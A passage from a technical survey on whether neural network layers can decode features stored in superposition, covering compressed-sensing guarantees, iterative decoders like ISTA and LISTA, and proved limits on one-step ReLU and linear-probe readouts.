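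Khodak points out that typical-case versions of RIP don't explain the result, because they require the columns in a typical support to be nearly perpendicular, and training aligned words that occur together. He uses polytopes to explain it instead. Word counts are non-negative, so basis pursuit with that constraint recovers a document if its word vectors are the corners of a face of the convex hull of all the word vectors and the origin. A set of vectors forms such a face if a hyperplane passes through them and leaves the origin and all the other word vectors strictly on one side. Such a hyperplane is easier to find when words that occur together lie close together and the rest of the vocabulary lies far away. Researchers can efficiently check whether any given document meets the face condition, but Arora and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation of why training produces vectors that meet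 it to later work.

This experiment provides little direct evidence about the hidden layers of a modern language model, where the features aren't words and W is unknown. But it shows that overlap between features that occur together, like the overlap Nelson and colleagues measured, needn't make recovery worse. It also gives a reason to expect worse recovery on unusual combinations of features.

### The training objective can improve or ruin a matrix

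Small networks allow a cleaner test because the researcher chooses the features. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 networks, most of them with twice as many features as neurons. They trained some to minimise the squared error and others to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. For each network they calculated a frontier for the feature that is hardest to detect. A frontier of 4.5 means that a linear rule can detect every feature as long as no more than four are active.

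| Neurons (with twice as many features) | Fourth-power loss | Squared loss | Random, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 |

Training with the fourth-power loss produced a better matrix than a random one. With the squared loss, at least one feature became undetectable once two features were active, and the leverage ratio rose to between 18 and 32. Borobia and colleagues attribute this to large differences in the lengths of the feature vectors, since a mixture of the other vectors can easily imitate a short one.

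The advantage of training over chance shrank from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. It is unclear whether this reflects a real limit or happened because the larger networks were trained for the same number of steps as the smaller ones. Either way, extrapolating to layers with thousands of neurons would be risky.

### RIP for matrices with correlated entries

Some theory covers matrices that are partly fixed and partly random. Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson consider W = XR, where X is any fixed matrix and R is random with independent columns, so the entries of W can be strongly correlated. If X is suitably scaled and its stable rank is at least a constant times k log(n/k), then W satisfies RIP with high probability. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. This dependence on n and k is optimal in general.

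Stable rank can be far smaller than ordinary rank. Suppose R gives the features in the running example random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and X amplifies one neuron tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged. X still has rank 4,096, but its stable rank is (100 + 4,095)/100 ≈ 42, while k ln(n/k) is about 920, so the theorem gives no guarantee for 100 active features. Yet without noise, as in the earlier example of an amplified neuron, basis pursuit recovers the same inputs as it does without the amplification.

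Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson apply their theorem to linear networks in which the first layer, R, is random and X is the product of the later layers' weight matrices. This describes a network at initialisation better than a trained one. Each column of XR is an independent random vector multiplied by X, so the theorem allows correlations between neurons. But it doesn't allow the direction for "puppy" to depend on the direction for "dog", which is the kind of dependence that training creates.

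Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also start from random weights. They treat an image as a sparse combination of a network's filters (small patterns that the network compares with the input at every position). They show that the matrix of shifted filters satisfies a weaker form of RIP that covers only certain patterns of active filters. Restricting the patterns is a sensible way to bring the theory closer to real inputs, but whether the result applies to a trained network still depends on how closely its filters resemble random ones.

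### Which guarantee can one use for a real model?

The evidence doesn't support applying any worst-case guarantee to a trained language model, because pairs of nearly identical or nearly opposite directions violate both the coherence and RIP conditions.

The Donoho–Tanner threshold is more useful, but only as an estimate, because it assumes that the directions are random and independent of the inputs. An average overlap close to that of random directions doesn't establish that a trained matrix meets this assumption. The 1,310 dimensions calculated earlier are best treated as the number that random directions would need. Judging by the word vectors, a trained matrix could need fewer dimensions on familiar inputs and more on strange ones.

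We can still use the test described earlier to prove that basis pursuit recovers a particular input. The test works for any matrix, trained or random, as long as the dictionary is correct and h is exactly Wx.

Real activations don't satisfy that last condition. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, the standard SAE on Pythia-160M left a squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length one, which is an error of length 0.41. Even if its dictionary satisfied RIP with θ_2k = 1/3, Cai and Zhang's noise bound would allow the recovered features to be off by 6.2 × 0.41 ≈ 2.5, while guessing that no features are active would give an error of about 1.

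## Why does a network layer not run the optimisation that recovery assumes?

Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each input, usually by repeating a simple step many times. Each repeat removes some of the remaining interference from the estimate. A layer has only one matrix multiplication and one simple non-linearity, which is enough for a single step. Deeper networks can take more steps, but the computation each step needs grows with the number of features, which may be hundreds of times the number of neurons.

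### How an iterative decoder works

The usual algorithms solve a slightly relaxed form of basis pursuit, in which Wz needn't match h exactly. They look for the vector z that minimises

F(z) = ½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖_1,

where the positive number λ sets how heavily F penalises the l1 norm. As λ shrinks to zero, the minimiser approaches the basis pursuit solution.

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from the estimate x̂ = 0. Each pass has four steps:

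1. Compute the residual r = h − Wx̂, the part of the activations that the current estimate doesn't explain.
2. Take the inner product of r with every column of W.
3. Multiply these n numbers by 1/L and add them to x̂. Here L is the largest eigenvalue of W^T W.
4. Shrink every entry of x̂ towards zero by λ/L, and set entries smaller than λ/L to zero.

If strengths can't be negative, step 4 subtracts λ/L from every entry and sets negative results to zero, which is the same as applying a ReLU with a bias of −λ/L.

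Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, prove that after t passes F exceeds its minimum by at most

L‖x*‖² / (2t),

where x* is the minimiser. Each pass reduces the squared distance between x̂ and x* by at least 2/L times the excess in F that remains after the pass. The squared distance starts at ‖x*‖² and can't fall below zero, so the excesses over t passes add up to at most L‖x*‖²/2. F never rises, so the last excess is the smallest and is at most a t-th of that sum.

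The same paper introduces FISTA, an accelerated version that starts each pass from a point slightly beyond the current estimate, in the direction of the latest change. This adds almost no computation to a pass, and the bound becomes 2L‖x*‖²/(t + 1)². When Beck and Teboulle sharpened a blurred photograph, FISTA reached a lower value of F in 100 passes than ISTA did in 1,000. *Local Linear Convergence of ISTA and FISTA on the LASSO Problem* (2015) shows that both algorithms speed up near the solution, where the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per pass.

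In the running example, L is about 276 if the feature directions are random. With 100 active features of strength 1, F starts at about 50. The bounds guarantee that F is within 0.5 of its minimum after about 28,000 passes of ISTA or 330 of FISTA. These are worst-case figures, and real runs can be much faster. Approximate message passing, which is closely related to ISTA, needed only about ten passes in the same example, but its analysis relies on W being random.

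### A false feature that later passes remove

Take four features in three dimensions, with directions

w_1 = (1, 0, 0), w_2 = (0, 1, 0), w_3 = (0, 0, 1), w_4 = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

Let x = (1, 0.4, 0, 0), so h = (1, 0.4, 0). No other non-negative vector gives these activations. Reading every feature directly gives

W^T h = (1, 0.4, 0, 0.6).

Feature 4 is inactive, but its overlap with feature 1 gives it a reading of 0.6. That is higher than the reading for feature 2, which is active, so any common threshold that removes feature 4 also removes feature 2.

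For this matrix L = 2. With λ = 0.1 and non-negative strengths, ISTA gives the following estimates.

| Pass | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| True strengths | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

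After the first pass, the residual is (0.4, 0.25, −0.2). The last entry is negative because the false feature 4 predicts activity in the third neuron and there isn't any, which counts against feature 4. Feature 1 also accounts for more and more of the activity in the first neuron, leaving less for feature 4 to explain. By the tenth pass, feature 4 has disappeared. This process, in which one cause accounts for evidence that seemed to support another, is called explaining away.

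From then on, the remaining error halves with every pass. The limit has the right support, but each active strength is too low by λ. Fitting the strengths of features 1 and 2 to h by least squares would restore the exact values.

More similar directions take longer to separate. If the overlap between features 1 and 4 were 0.9 instead of 0.6, ISTA would need 44 passes to remove the false feature.

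### The toy model takes only the first step

When x̂ = 0, the residual is h itself, so the first pass of ISTA computes

ReLU(W^T h/L − λ/L).

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues computes ReLU(W^T h + b), which has the same form, with a step of size 1 and a separate learned bias for each feature. It never subtracts Wx̂ from h, so it can't use its estimate of one feature to correct for the interference that feature causes in another.

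Separate biases don't make up for this. In the example, feature 4 gets a reading of 0.6 when x = (1, 0.4, 0, 0), and also when x = (0, 0, 0, 0.6), where it is the only active feature. ReLU returns the same output in both cases, whatever the bias.

Giving the neuron weights other than w_4 isn't enough either. Because w_4 = 0.6w_1 + 0.8w_3, weights that respond positively to neither w_1 nor w_3 can't respond positively to w_4. A negative bias helps only at some strengths. With weights (2.5, 0, 2.5) and a bias of −2.5, the neuron returns 1 when feature 4 alone has strength 1, and 0 when feature 1 or 3 alone has any strength up to 1. But it also returns 0 when feature 4 alone has strength 0.6.

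### What each further pass would cost

Another pass of the optimisation needs the current estimate x̂, which has n entries, but the layer has only m neurons. In the running example, a layer of 4,096 neurons would have to hold a million numbers. Storing the estimate in compressed form, as Wx̂, doesn't help, because the next pass would have to decode it again.

Some algorithms avoid storing x̂ by working with a vector of only m entries, like the vector u in the test for a single input. But they still have to compare that vector with all n columns and apply a non-linear function to each result, which in a network takes a hidden layer of a million neurons. The hidden layers in transformer blocks are commonly about four times as wide as the activation vector, or about 16,000 neurons here.

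Recovery also takes far more computation than a layer performs. Gregor and LeCun (2010) state in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* that an ISTA pass takes on the order of mn operations. If x̂ is sparse, computing the residual takes little computation, but taking its inner product with every column still requires about 4.1 billion multiplications in the running example. A layer that maps 4,096 neurons to 4,096 neurons uses about 17 million. One pass therefore takes about as much computation as 244 such layers, and 330 passes of FISTA take about as much as 80,000 layers.

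Even the toy model's single step takes too much computation at this scale, since its output has one entry per feature. In a real network, each neuron in the next layer computes one weighted sum of the activations and responds to the features those weights pick out, without the layer listing every feature. Elhage and colleagues give this as a reason to expect linear representations. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can select it in a single step. If decoding takes ten layers, the network can't use the result until ten layers later.

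ISTA also normally runs until its estimate stops changing, so the number of passes depends on the input. In the four-feature example, ISTA finds the right support on the first pass if only feature 2 is active, but it takes ten passes for the input in the table. A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, so it must either have enough layers for the hardest inputs or get some of those inputs wrong.

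### Two hidden layers suffice in principle

These obstacles concern how much computation recovery takes. In *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer (2023) determine what ReLU networks with a linear output layer can compute if we ignore their size.

With one hidden layer, recovery fails even for a single active feature if its strength can have either sign and any size. For at least one such input, the error is at least √(1 − m/n) times the length of x, however wide the hidden layer is. In the running example, this lower bound is 99.8% of the length of x, hardly better than the 100% error from guessing that no features are active.

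We can see why by looking at a feature and its negative. For very large strengths the biases hardly matter, so we can write the network as f(h) = B ReLU(Ah). Since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, we have

f(h) − f(−h) = BAh.

If the network recovered both x and −x, this difference would equal 2x for every feature. BAW would then be twice the n-by-n identity, which has rank n, but BAW has rank at most m.

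The argument doesn't apply if feature strengths can't be negative. As we saw, when three features have directions 120 degrees apart, a single ReLU layer recovers every non-negative input with one active feature.

With two hidden layers, the network can recover every k-sparse input to any desired relative accuracy if θ_2k is below 1. Recovery is also stable. If θ_2k = 1/3, noise of length ε adds at most 4.5ε to the error, and a tail of weak features adds at most five times its l1 norm.

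When θ_2k is below 1, the map from h to x is continuous, and by a standard theorem one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set. The other hidden layer computes the l1 norm of h, which lets the network handle inputs of any size.

That first hidden layer needs only 2m neurons, or 8,192 in the running example. Bamberger and colleagues don't specify a width for the second layer or show how to construct it, and the number of neurons needed for general approximations of this kind can grow exponentially with m. The theorem even covers matrices for which basis pursuit can fail. It therefore shows that a feedforward network can decode sparse features, but gives no reason to think that one of practical size can.

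### Training a network to need fewer passes

Gregor and LeCun found a way to make the number of passes much smaller. They rewrote a pass of ISTA as

x̂ ← shrink(Ah + Gx̂), with A = W^T/L and G = I − W^T W/L.

The feedback matrix G lets features suppress one another when their directions overlap. Writing out a fixed number of passes one after another gives a feedforward network whose layers share weights. In learned ISTA, or LISTA, Gregor and LeCun trained A, G and the thresholds to predict the minimiser of F instead of calculating them from W.

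Learned feedback could solve the four-feature example in one round. The direct readings are (1, 0.4, 0, 0.6). If feature 1 suppresses feature 4 by 0.6 times feature 1's reading, and feature 4 does not suppress feature 1, the result is exactly (1, 0.4, 0, 0). But if only feature 4 is active, with strength 1, the same rule reduces its reading to 0.64 and leaves a false reading of 0.6 for feature 1. One-way suppression therefore suits data in which feature 1 is common and feature 4 is rare.

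Gregor and LeCun tested LISTA on image patches of 100 pixels, with dictionaries of 100 or 400 features. The table gives the squared error between each prediction and the minimiser of F.

| Decoder | 100 features | 400 features |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of FISTA | 21 | 22 |
| Trained encoder, no feedback | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, one round of feedback | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, seven rounds of feedback | 0.52 | 1.62 |

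FISTA needed 18 passes to match one round of LISTA with 100 features, and 35 passes with 400. Training also greatly improves the encoder without feedback, so the first pass of ISTA understates how well a trained layer of the same form can do. But such a layer still can't explain away, which means suppressing one feature because another already accounts for the input. Gregor and LeCun give the example of two filters that respond to edges at nearly the same angle. An edge that matches the first filter activates both, even though the first alone would account for it.

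LISTA can beat FISTA because it solves a narrower problem. Moreau and Bruna (2016) note that ISTA and FISTA are optimal among first-order methods but do not use the distribution of the inputs. According to *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), LISTA's speed-up extends to new data as long as they follow the training distribution. A sparse autoencoder's encoder depends on its training data in the same way, and usually has no feedback.

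A theorem by Chen and others, cited by Bamberger and colleagues, also gives a guarantee for every sufficiently sparse input with bounded strengths. With suitable weights, LISTA's error falls exponentially with the number of passes, and the number needed for a given accuracy grows only as log k. But the proof relies on coherence and requires k² to be at most about m. With 100 active features, that requires at least about 10,000 dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover the running example.

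LISTA reduces the number of passes but not the size of the estimate. With a million features, G would have 10^12 entries. Gregor and LeCun removed about 80% of the entries in their matrix, which raised the error modestly, from about 1.6 to 2.0, in a version with one round of feedback. Removing the same share of G would still leave 200 billion entries.

Better decoding may not help much with the task a network is trained for. Gregor and LeCun also classified handwritten digits from sparse codes, using a similar learned method that updates one feature at a time. The classifier's error rate was 2.65% with no feedback, 2.32% after ten updates and 2.15% with the exact minimiser. This test had only as many features as pixels, so explaining away may matter more when features greatly outnumber dimensions. Still, if the gain is this small, training is unlikely to produce layers that do the decoding.

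### Reading a deep network as a series of decoders

Perhaps an ordinary deep network already does something like this across its layers. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016), Papyan, Romano and Elad start from the fact that a ReLU with a negative bias is the same as thresholding a non-negative estimate. They assume that the input is a sparse combination of the first layer's filters, that the coefficients of that combination are themselves a sparse combination of the second layer's filters, and so on. The forward pass then estimates each layer's coefficients with one thresholding step.

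In the layered model, each layer computes a new code with a new dictionary, and any error becomes noise for the next layer. The layers therefore don't act as successive passes of ISTA, which uses the same h and W on every pass to correct the same estimate.

Papyan and colleagues prove that thresholding can still find the right support. Let x_min and x_max be the smallest and largest strengths among the active features. Without noise, one layer succeeds with a suitable threshold if

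k < ½ (1 + x_min/(μ x_max)).

This condition follows from comparing the worst-case readings for active and inactive features. The reading for the weakest active feature is at least x_min − (k − 1)μx_max, since each of the other k − 1 active features can subtract at most μx_max. The reading for an inactive feature is at most kμx_max. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, some threshold separates active features from inactive ones, and rearranging that inequality gives the condition.

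When all strengths are equal, this condition is the same as the coherence condition for basis pursuit. Unequal strengths make it stricter but don't affect the condition for basis pursuit. In the running example, the limit is therefore still 32 active features if they are equally strong, but it falls to three if the weakest is a tenth as strong as the strongest. In a convolutional network, the limit applies to each local region of the image, so the whole image can have many more active features.

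Even when the layers find the right support, the strengths they compute remain slightly wrong, because they never do the least-squares fit that would correct them. Papyan and colleagues prove a bound on this error for each layer, but the bound can grow with depth.

Their model also gives every feature its own neuron in the layer that estimates it, so it doesn't describe a network that stores a million features in 4,096 neurons. It supports the idea that a ReLU layer can act as a simple decoder, but doesn't show how a layer could decode features while keeping them compressed.

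### Sparse recovery inside a transformer

Transformers allow a more direct test, because researchers can give them a sparse recovery problem as input. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) puts the rows of a measurement matrix in the prompt, along with the measurements of an unknown sparse vector. The transformer must predict the measurement for a new row.

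A theorem shows that suitable weights make each transformer layer carry out one pass of a LISTA-like algorithm. Attention, which combines information from different positions in the prompt, computes the residual and its inner products with the columns, and the feedforward part then applies the threshold. The error falls exponentially with the number of layers. Because the matrix is in the prompt, the same weights work for different matrices, unlike those of ordinary LISTA. The theorem requires the number of measurements to grow roughly as k² log n, far more than basis pursuit needs when k is large.

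Liu and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers on problems with 20 unknowns, three of them non-zero, and ten measurements. The transformers predicted more accurately than 12 passes of ISTA or FISTA. When the non-zero entries always fell among the first ten positions, the transformers became much more accurate, while ISTA and FISTA improved little. The transformers had evidently learned a pattern in the data that these general algorithms don't use.

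This is good evidence that training can find an effective sparse decoder that spans several layers. The experiments compare prediction errors, though, so they don't establish that the trained transformers use the algorithm in the proof. The task also differs from decoding a network's own features, since the prompt contains the measurement matrix and training rewards recovery directly.

The transformers also did not have to work in superposition. For n unknowns, the construction uses 2n + 2 numbers at each position in the prompt, enough to hold the whole estimate and a row of the matrix. The trained models had widths of 42 and 256 for 20 unknowns. For a million features, the same construction would need a width of about two million.

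## How much capacity is lost when a layer reads features in one step?

A layer that reads its features in one step can handle far fewer active features than basis pursuit can. With random directions in the running example, basis pursuit recovers a typical input with about 370 active features, while a single ReLU step with a cut-off of one half starts making mistakes at around 32. If the layer must read every possible combination of active features correctly, the number of dimensions has to grow almost as k², whereas for basis pursuit it only has to grow as k log(n/k).

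### One linear probe per feature

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs for all its features to be linearly readable. This means that for every k-sparse input with feature strengths x_i between −1 and 1, each feature's probe vector v_i must give a reading ⟨v_i, h⟩ within ε of x_i. We can choose both W and the probes.

On the order of k² log n dimensions are provably enough. The simplest choice is to use each feature's own direction as its probe. If the directions have length one, the error in a reading is the interference from at most k other features, each contributing at most μ. The error is therefore below ε if μ is below ε/k.

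Random directions achieve this. Let every entry of W be 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. The inner product of two columns is then the average of m random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds ε/k in absolute value by 2 exp(−mε²/(2k²)). Adding up this probability over all pairs of columns gives less than 1 once

m ≥ 4(k²/ε²) ln n,

so at least one such matrix has no pair above the limit. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with m. The square of k appears because the proof allows for all k interference terms having the same sign and the maximum size.

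With the constants in this proof, 4,096 dimensions are enough to read a million features to within 1/2 when up to four are active. For 100 active features, the formula gives 2.2 million dimensions, which is useless because a million neurons could hold one feature each. An ideal equiangular frame would reduce this to about 38,500 dimensions.

### Why separate probes cannot avoid the square

To prove a lower bound, we have to show that some probe must respond to the wrong features, even when we choose the probes separately from the feature directions. Showing that some directions must overlap isn't enough, because suitable probes can sometimes read overlapping features perfectly, as they did with "cat" and "happy".

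Garg and colleagues prove such a bound, of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). Let M be the n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ⟨v_i, w_j⟩, the response of probe i to feature j. As noted earlier, the rank of this matrix is at most m. The proof has four steps:

1. If only feature i is active, with strength 1, its reading must be within ε of 1, so every diagonal entry of M is close to 1. If k other features are active and feature i is not, their entries in row i must add up to less than ε in absolute value.
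2. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If the other entries of an r-by-r matrix are all below η, its rank is at least a constant times log r/(η² log(1/η)). Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of r = n/(4k + 1) features, with η close to ε/k. If m is too small, every such group contains two features for which at least one probe responds to the other feature by more than ε/k.
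3. Now draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between any two features that interfere this strongly. Every group of r points contains a line. Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph can have without r points that are all connected, then implies that this graph has at least n²/(2r) − n/2 lines. (We apply the theorem to the missing lines.) Each line corresponds to a large entry in M, so some row has at least n/(2r) − 1/2 = 2k of them.
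4. By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of those 2k entries have the same sign. Activating the corresponding k features at full strength gives feature i a reading of more than ε in absolute value, although it is inactive. This contradicts step 1.

Applying Alon's theorem once to the whole of M would give only one interfering pair, so the proof uses the graph argument to find a single probe that k features all push in the same direction.

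The theorem holds for a fixed error ε greater than √(5k³/n), so an error below 1/2 requires more than 20k³ features. With a million features, k can be at most 36, and k = 100 would require more than 20 million. In the running example, ε would have to exceed 2.2, but a probe that always returned zero would be off by at most 1. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction unimportant because they have in mind values of k around log n, which is about 14 here. Shi and colleagues include that assumption about k in their statement of the result.

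If we ignore the restriction and set the unknown constant to 1, the formula gives 20,000 dimensions for the running example, about 15 times the threshold for basis pursuit. That figure only illustrates how the bound scales and is not a result of the theorem.

Linear probes are thus a much stronger requirement than linear representation. Peng and colleagues don't require linear probes and instead use compressed sensing to make the features accessible.

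### Adding a threshold

A later layer may only need to know whether a feature is active. Suppose that features are either on (1) or off (0), and that the layer applies a threshold after the probe, reporting feature i as on when ⟨v_i, h⟩ exceeds a cut-off t_i. Garg and colleagues prove that getting every decision right for every k-sparse input still takes at least the same order of dimensions as before.

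The argument changes little. We can scale each probe so that it responds to its own feature with a value of 1. Probe i then reads 0 when nothing is active and 1 when only feature i is active, so the threshold t_i lies between 0 and 1. If m is too small, the graph argument gives k − 1 other features whose entries in row i have the same sign and all exceed 1/(k − 1) in absolute value. If the entries are positive, activating those features alone pushes the reading above 1, and the layer reports feature i when it is absent. If they are negative, activating those features together with feature i pushes the reading below 0, and the layer misses feature i.

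A ReLU with a bias has a positive output exactly when the reading exceeds some cut-off, so it makes the same decisions as a threshold and the bound applies to it too. Garg and colleagues state the result for k below √n, but the step that uses Alon's theorem requires n to be above roughly 4k³. With 100 active features, that means more than about four million features in total, so the theorem again doesn't cover the running example.

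A result in Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition*, does give proved limits for the running example. It uses the leverages ℓ_i defined earlier, which add up to at most m. Some feature therefore has a leverage of at most m/n ≈ 0.0041. We can write the direction of that feature as a weighted sum of the other directions in which the squared weights add up to ℓ_i/(1 − ℓ_i). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the weights then add up to at most 64.13. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

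w_i + (a positive combination of some directions) = (a positive combination of other directions).

No weight is above 1, and the weights on each side add up to less than 66. So the left side is an average of activation vectors with feature i on, and the right side is an average of activation vectors with it off. Each of these vectors has at most 66 active features. A linear rule can't separate two sets of points that share an average, so with 4,096 dimensions, no choice of directions, probes and cut-offs can read every feature correctly for all inputs with up to 66 active features. For 100 active features, the same calculation gives a minimum of 9,700 dimensions.

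### Directions that overlap and probes that compensate

These lower bounds don't force the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which all the directions are close together and linear probes still work. A simplified version starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c_i and adds two neurons:

w_i = (c_i, 3, 0), v_i = (c_i, 0, 3).

The inner product of v_i and w_j is ⟨c_i, c_j⟩, so the readings are the same as they would be without the extra neurons. But the cosine between any two feature directions is now about 0.9, and that between a feature's direction and its own probe is only 0.1.

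This makes the readings sensitive to noise. If we rescale the feature vectors to length one, the probes must have length 10, and a reading can magnify an error in h tenfold. Garg and colleagues show that limiting these lengths also limits the overlaps. If no feature vector or probe is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's direction and its probe is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and a small ε, each probe must point almost along its feature's direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

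We therefore can't determine from the cosines between directions alone whether linear probes will work. The construction may also explain why a sparse autoencoder might learn different encoder and decoder vectors for the same feature. The encoder vector can serve as the probe and the decoder vector as the direction, so neither has to be the feature's single "true" vector.

### ReLU and every combination of on/off features

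The toy model uses each feature's direction as its probe. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse its decoder, ReLU(W^T W x + b), for features that are on or off. They require only that the output be positive for exactly the active features.

Consider all inputs with up to k active features. When feature i is off, its highest possible reading is the sum of its k largest positive inner products with other directions. When it is on, its lowest possible reading is ‖w_i‖² minus the sizes of its k − 1 most negative inner products. A suitable bias exists if and only if the first number is below the second for every feature:

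(sum of the k largest positive ⟨w_i, w_j⟩) + (sum of the sizes of the k − 1 most negative) < ‖w_i‖².

If there are too few inner products of either sign, the missing terms count as zero. This criterion is exact and, unlike the null space property, takes little computation to check, because it needs only the inner products used for mutual coherence.

For the three directions at 120 degrees, every inner product between different directions is −1/2. The left side is 1/2 when k = 2 and 1 when k = 3, so the decoder handles every input with up to two active features. For example, (1, 1, 0) gives readings of (1/2, 1/2, −1), and ReLU with zero bias finds the right support. The same decoder missed the second feature of (1, 0.4, 0), but that input can't occur when features are only on or off.

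In an equiangular tight frame, all the inner products between different directions are μ or −μ. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if n exceeds m + 1, at least one direction has enough inner products of each sign to make the left side equal to (2k − 1)μ. The decoder therefore works for every input exactly when

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Coherence gives the same limit on k for basis pursuit, where staying within it is sufficient but not necessary for recovery. One-step reading also requires it, so some combination of k active features fails as soon as k passes the limit. With the lowest coherence that the Welch bound allows in the running example, the limit is 32 active features. That number is idealised, because an equiangular tight frame of this shape would need 1/μ to be an odd integer, and 1/μ is 64.13.

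Random directions do worse. For Gaussian matrices, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%, the limit lies between a constant times √(m/log n) and a constant times √m. With their constants, the limit in the running example is between 2 and 215. An estimate based on the typical sizes of the largest overlaps suggests about six.

### ReLU and random combinations

Such failures require many features whose interference has the same sign. If the active features are chosen at random, most of the interference cancels. Ivanitskiy and colleagues let each feature be on independently with probability p, so that k = pn are active on average. They choose a bias that subtracts 1/2 and the average interference. For directions of length one, the value that enters the ReLU is then

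x_i − 1/2 + (the sum over all other features j of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩(x_j − p)).

The decoder finds the right support if this sum is below 1/2 in absolute value for every feature. Its terms are independent, have mean zero and are at most μ in size. Its variance is at most p times the largest eigenvalue of W^T W, which is n/m for a tight frame, so the variance is at most k/m. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds sums of this kind, gives

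P(|sum| ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2 exp(−(1/8) / (k/m + μ/6)).

There are n such sums. Adding up their failure probabilities shows that the decoder succeeds with probability at least 1 − q if

k ≤ m [1/(8 ln(2n/q)) − μ/6].

If μ is much smaller than 1/log n, this allows k to be of order m/log n.

In the running example with q = 0.01, the first term in the brackets is 0.0065. With the lowest possible coherence, the second is 0.0026, and the theorem guarantees recovery for an average of 16 active features. This calculation is rigorous for a frame with that coherence, but as noted, no such equiangular frame exists here. The theorem also gives no guarantee once μ exceeds 0.039, so it doesn't cover random directions, which have a coherence of about 0.11.

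That is a weakness of the proof, since a few unusually close pairs rarely matter for a random input. Borobia and colleagues prove a version for random directions that doesn't involve coherence. Thresholding at 1/2 finds the right support with high probability if m is at least a constant times k log n. They leave the constant unspecified, but we can estimate it by treating the interference as Gaussian with standard deviation √(k/m):

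- With 4,096 dimensions and a cut-off of 1/2, the decoder gets all million decisions right on 99% of inputs if about 32 features are active.
- Inactive features greatly outnumber active ones, so a higher cut-off works better. Raising it to about 0.6 increases the limit to about 46.
- With 100 active features and a cut-off of 1/2, the decoder reports about 690 features that aren't there.
- Getting everything right on 99% of inputs with 100 active features takes about 12,600 dimensions with a cut-off of 1/2, or 9,300 with the best cut-off. Basis pursuit needs about 1,310.

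These estimates apply to random directions, and the loss for trained directions could be larger or smaller. The loss matters less when few features are active. With 20 active features and a cut-off of 1/2, the same estimate allows more than 20 billion features in 4,096 dimensions.

### Why one theorem gives k² and another k log n

Both scalings can hold for the same matrix. As we saw with coherence, the total interference can reach about k/√m in the worst case but is closer to √(k/m) when the signs are mixed. Keeping it below 1/2 therefore requires m to grow as k² if every input must work, but only as k log n for a typical input. The log n factor is there because the interference must stay below 1/2 for all n features at once.

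The number of dimensions needed depends mainly on whether the readout must work for every input or only for typical ones, not on whether it uses a threshold. Garg and colleagues' extension shows that a readout that must work for every input still needs k² dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, even with a threshold. For a typical input, linear probes without a threshold can read every feature to within 1/2 using about k log n dimensions, because the interference is the same with or without a threshold.

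What a threshold can do is remove the remaining error. Borobia and colleagues prove that linear probes can't do this, however we choose them. Scale the probes so that every diagonal entry of M is 1. Because M has rank at most m, much the same argument as for the Welch bound shows that the average squared entry off the diagonal is at least

(n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

The same bound holds even when the probes differ from the directions. For random on/off inputs, it implies that the average squared error of a reading is at least about k/m. In the running example, a typical error is at least 0.156.

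Over all million readings, the squared errors add up to about 24,300, whereas guessing that every feature is off gives a total of 100. Shrinking the readings avoids such a large error, but the best linear estimate of independent, equally variable features explains only m/n of their variance, or 0.4%. Linear probes can therefore be useful for checking particular features even though they estimate x as a whole very poorly.

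Rounding the readings can remove this error. Borobia and colleagues consider n = m² random directions, or 16.8 million features in 4,096 dimensions. They prove that thresholding recovers a random support of size up to a constant times m/log m with high probability, even though every linear readout still has the error just described. By the Gaussian estimate, about 27 of the 16.8 million features can be active at once. A typical reading is then off by 0.08, and on 99% of inputs no reading is off by more than 1/2, so rounding gives every value exactly. The theorem's probability is over the random choice of both directions and input, so it doesn't guarantee recovery for a particular trained matrix.

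Rounding works only because the features are on or off. If some active features are half as strong as the others, the cut-off must drop to about 0.25, and the estimate of 32 active features in the running example falls to eight. Even when the support is right, the estimated strengths may be inaccurate. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a condition under which the rescaled ReLU output is within a chosen distance of x. For a distance of 1/2, this condition lowers the guaranteed average from 16 active features to 1.4.

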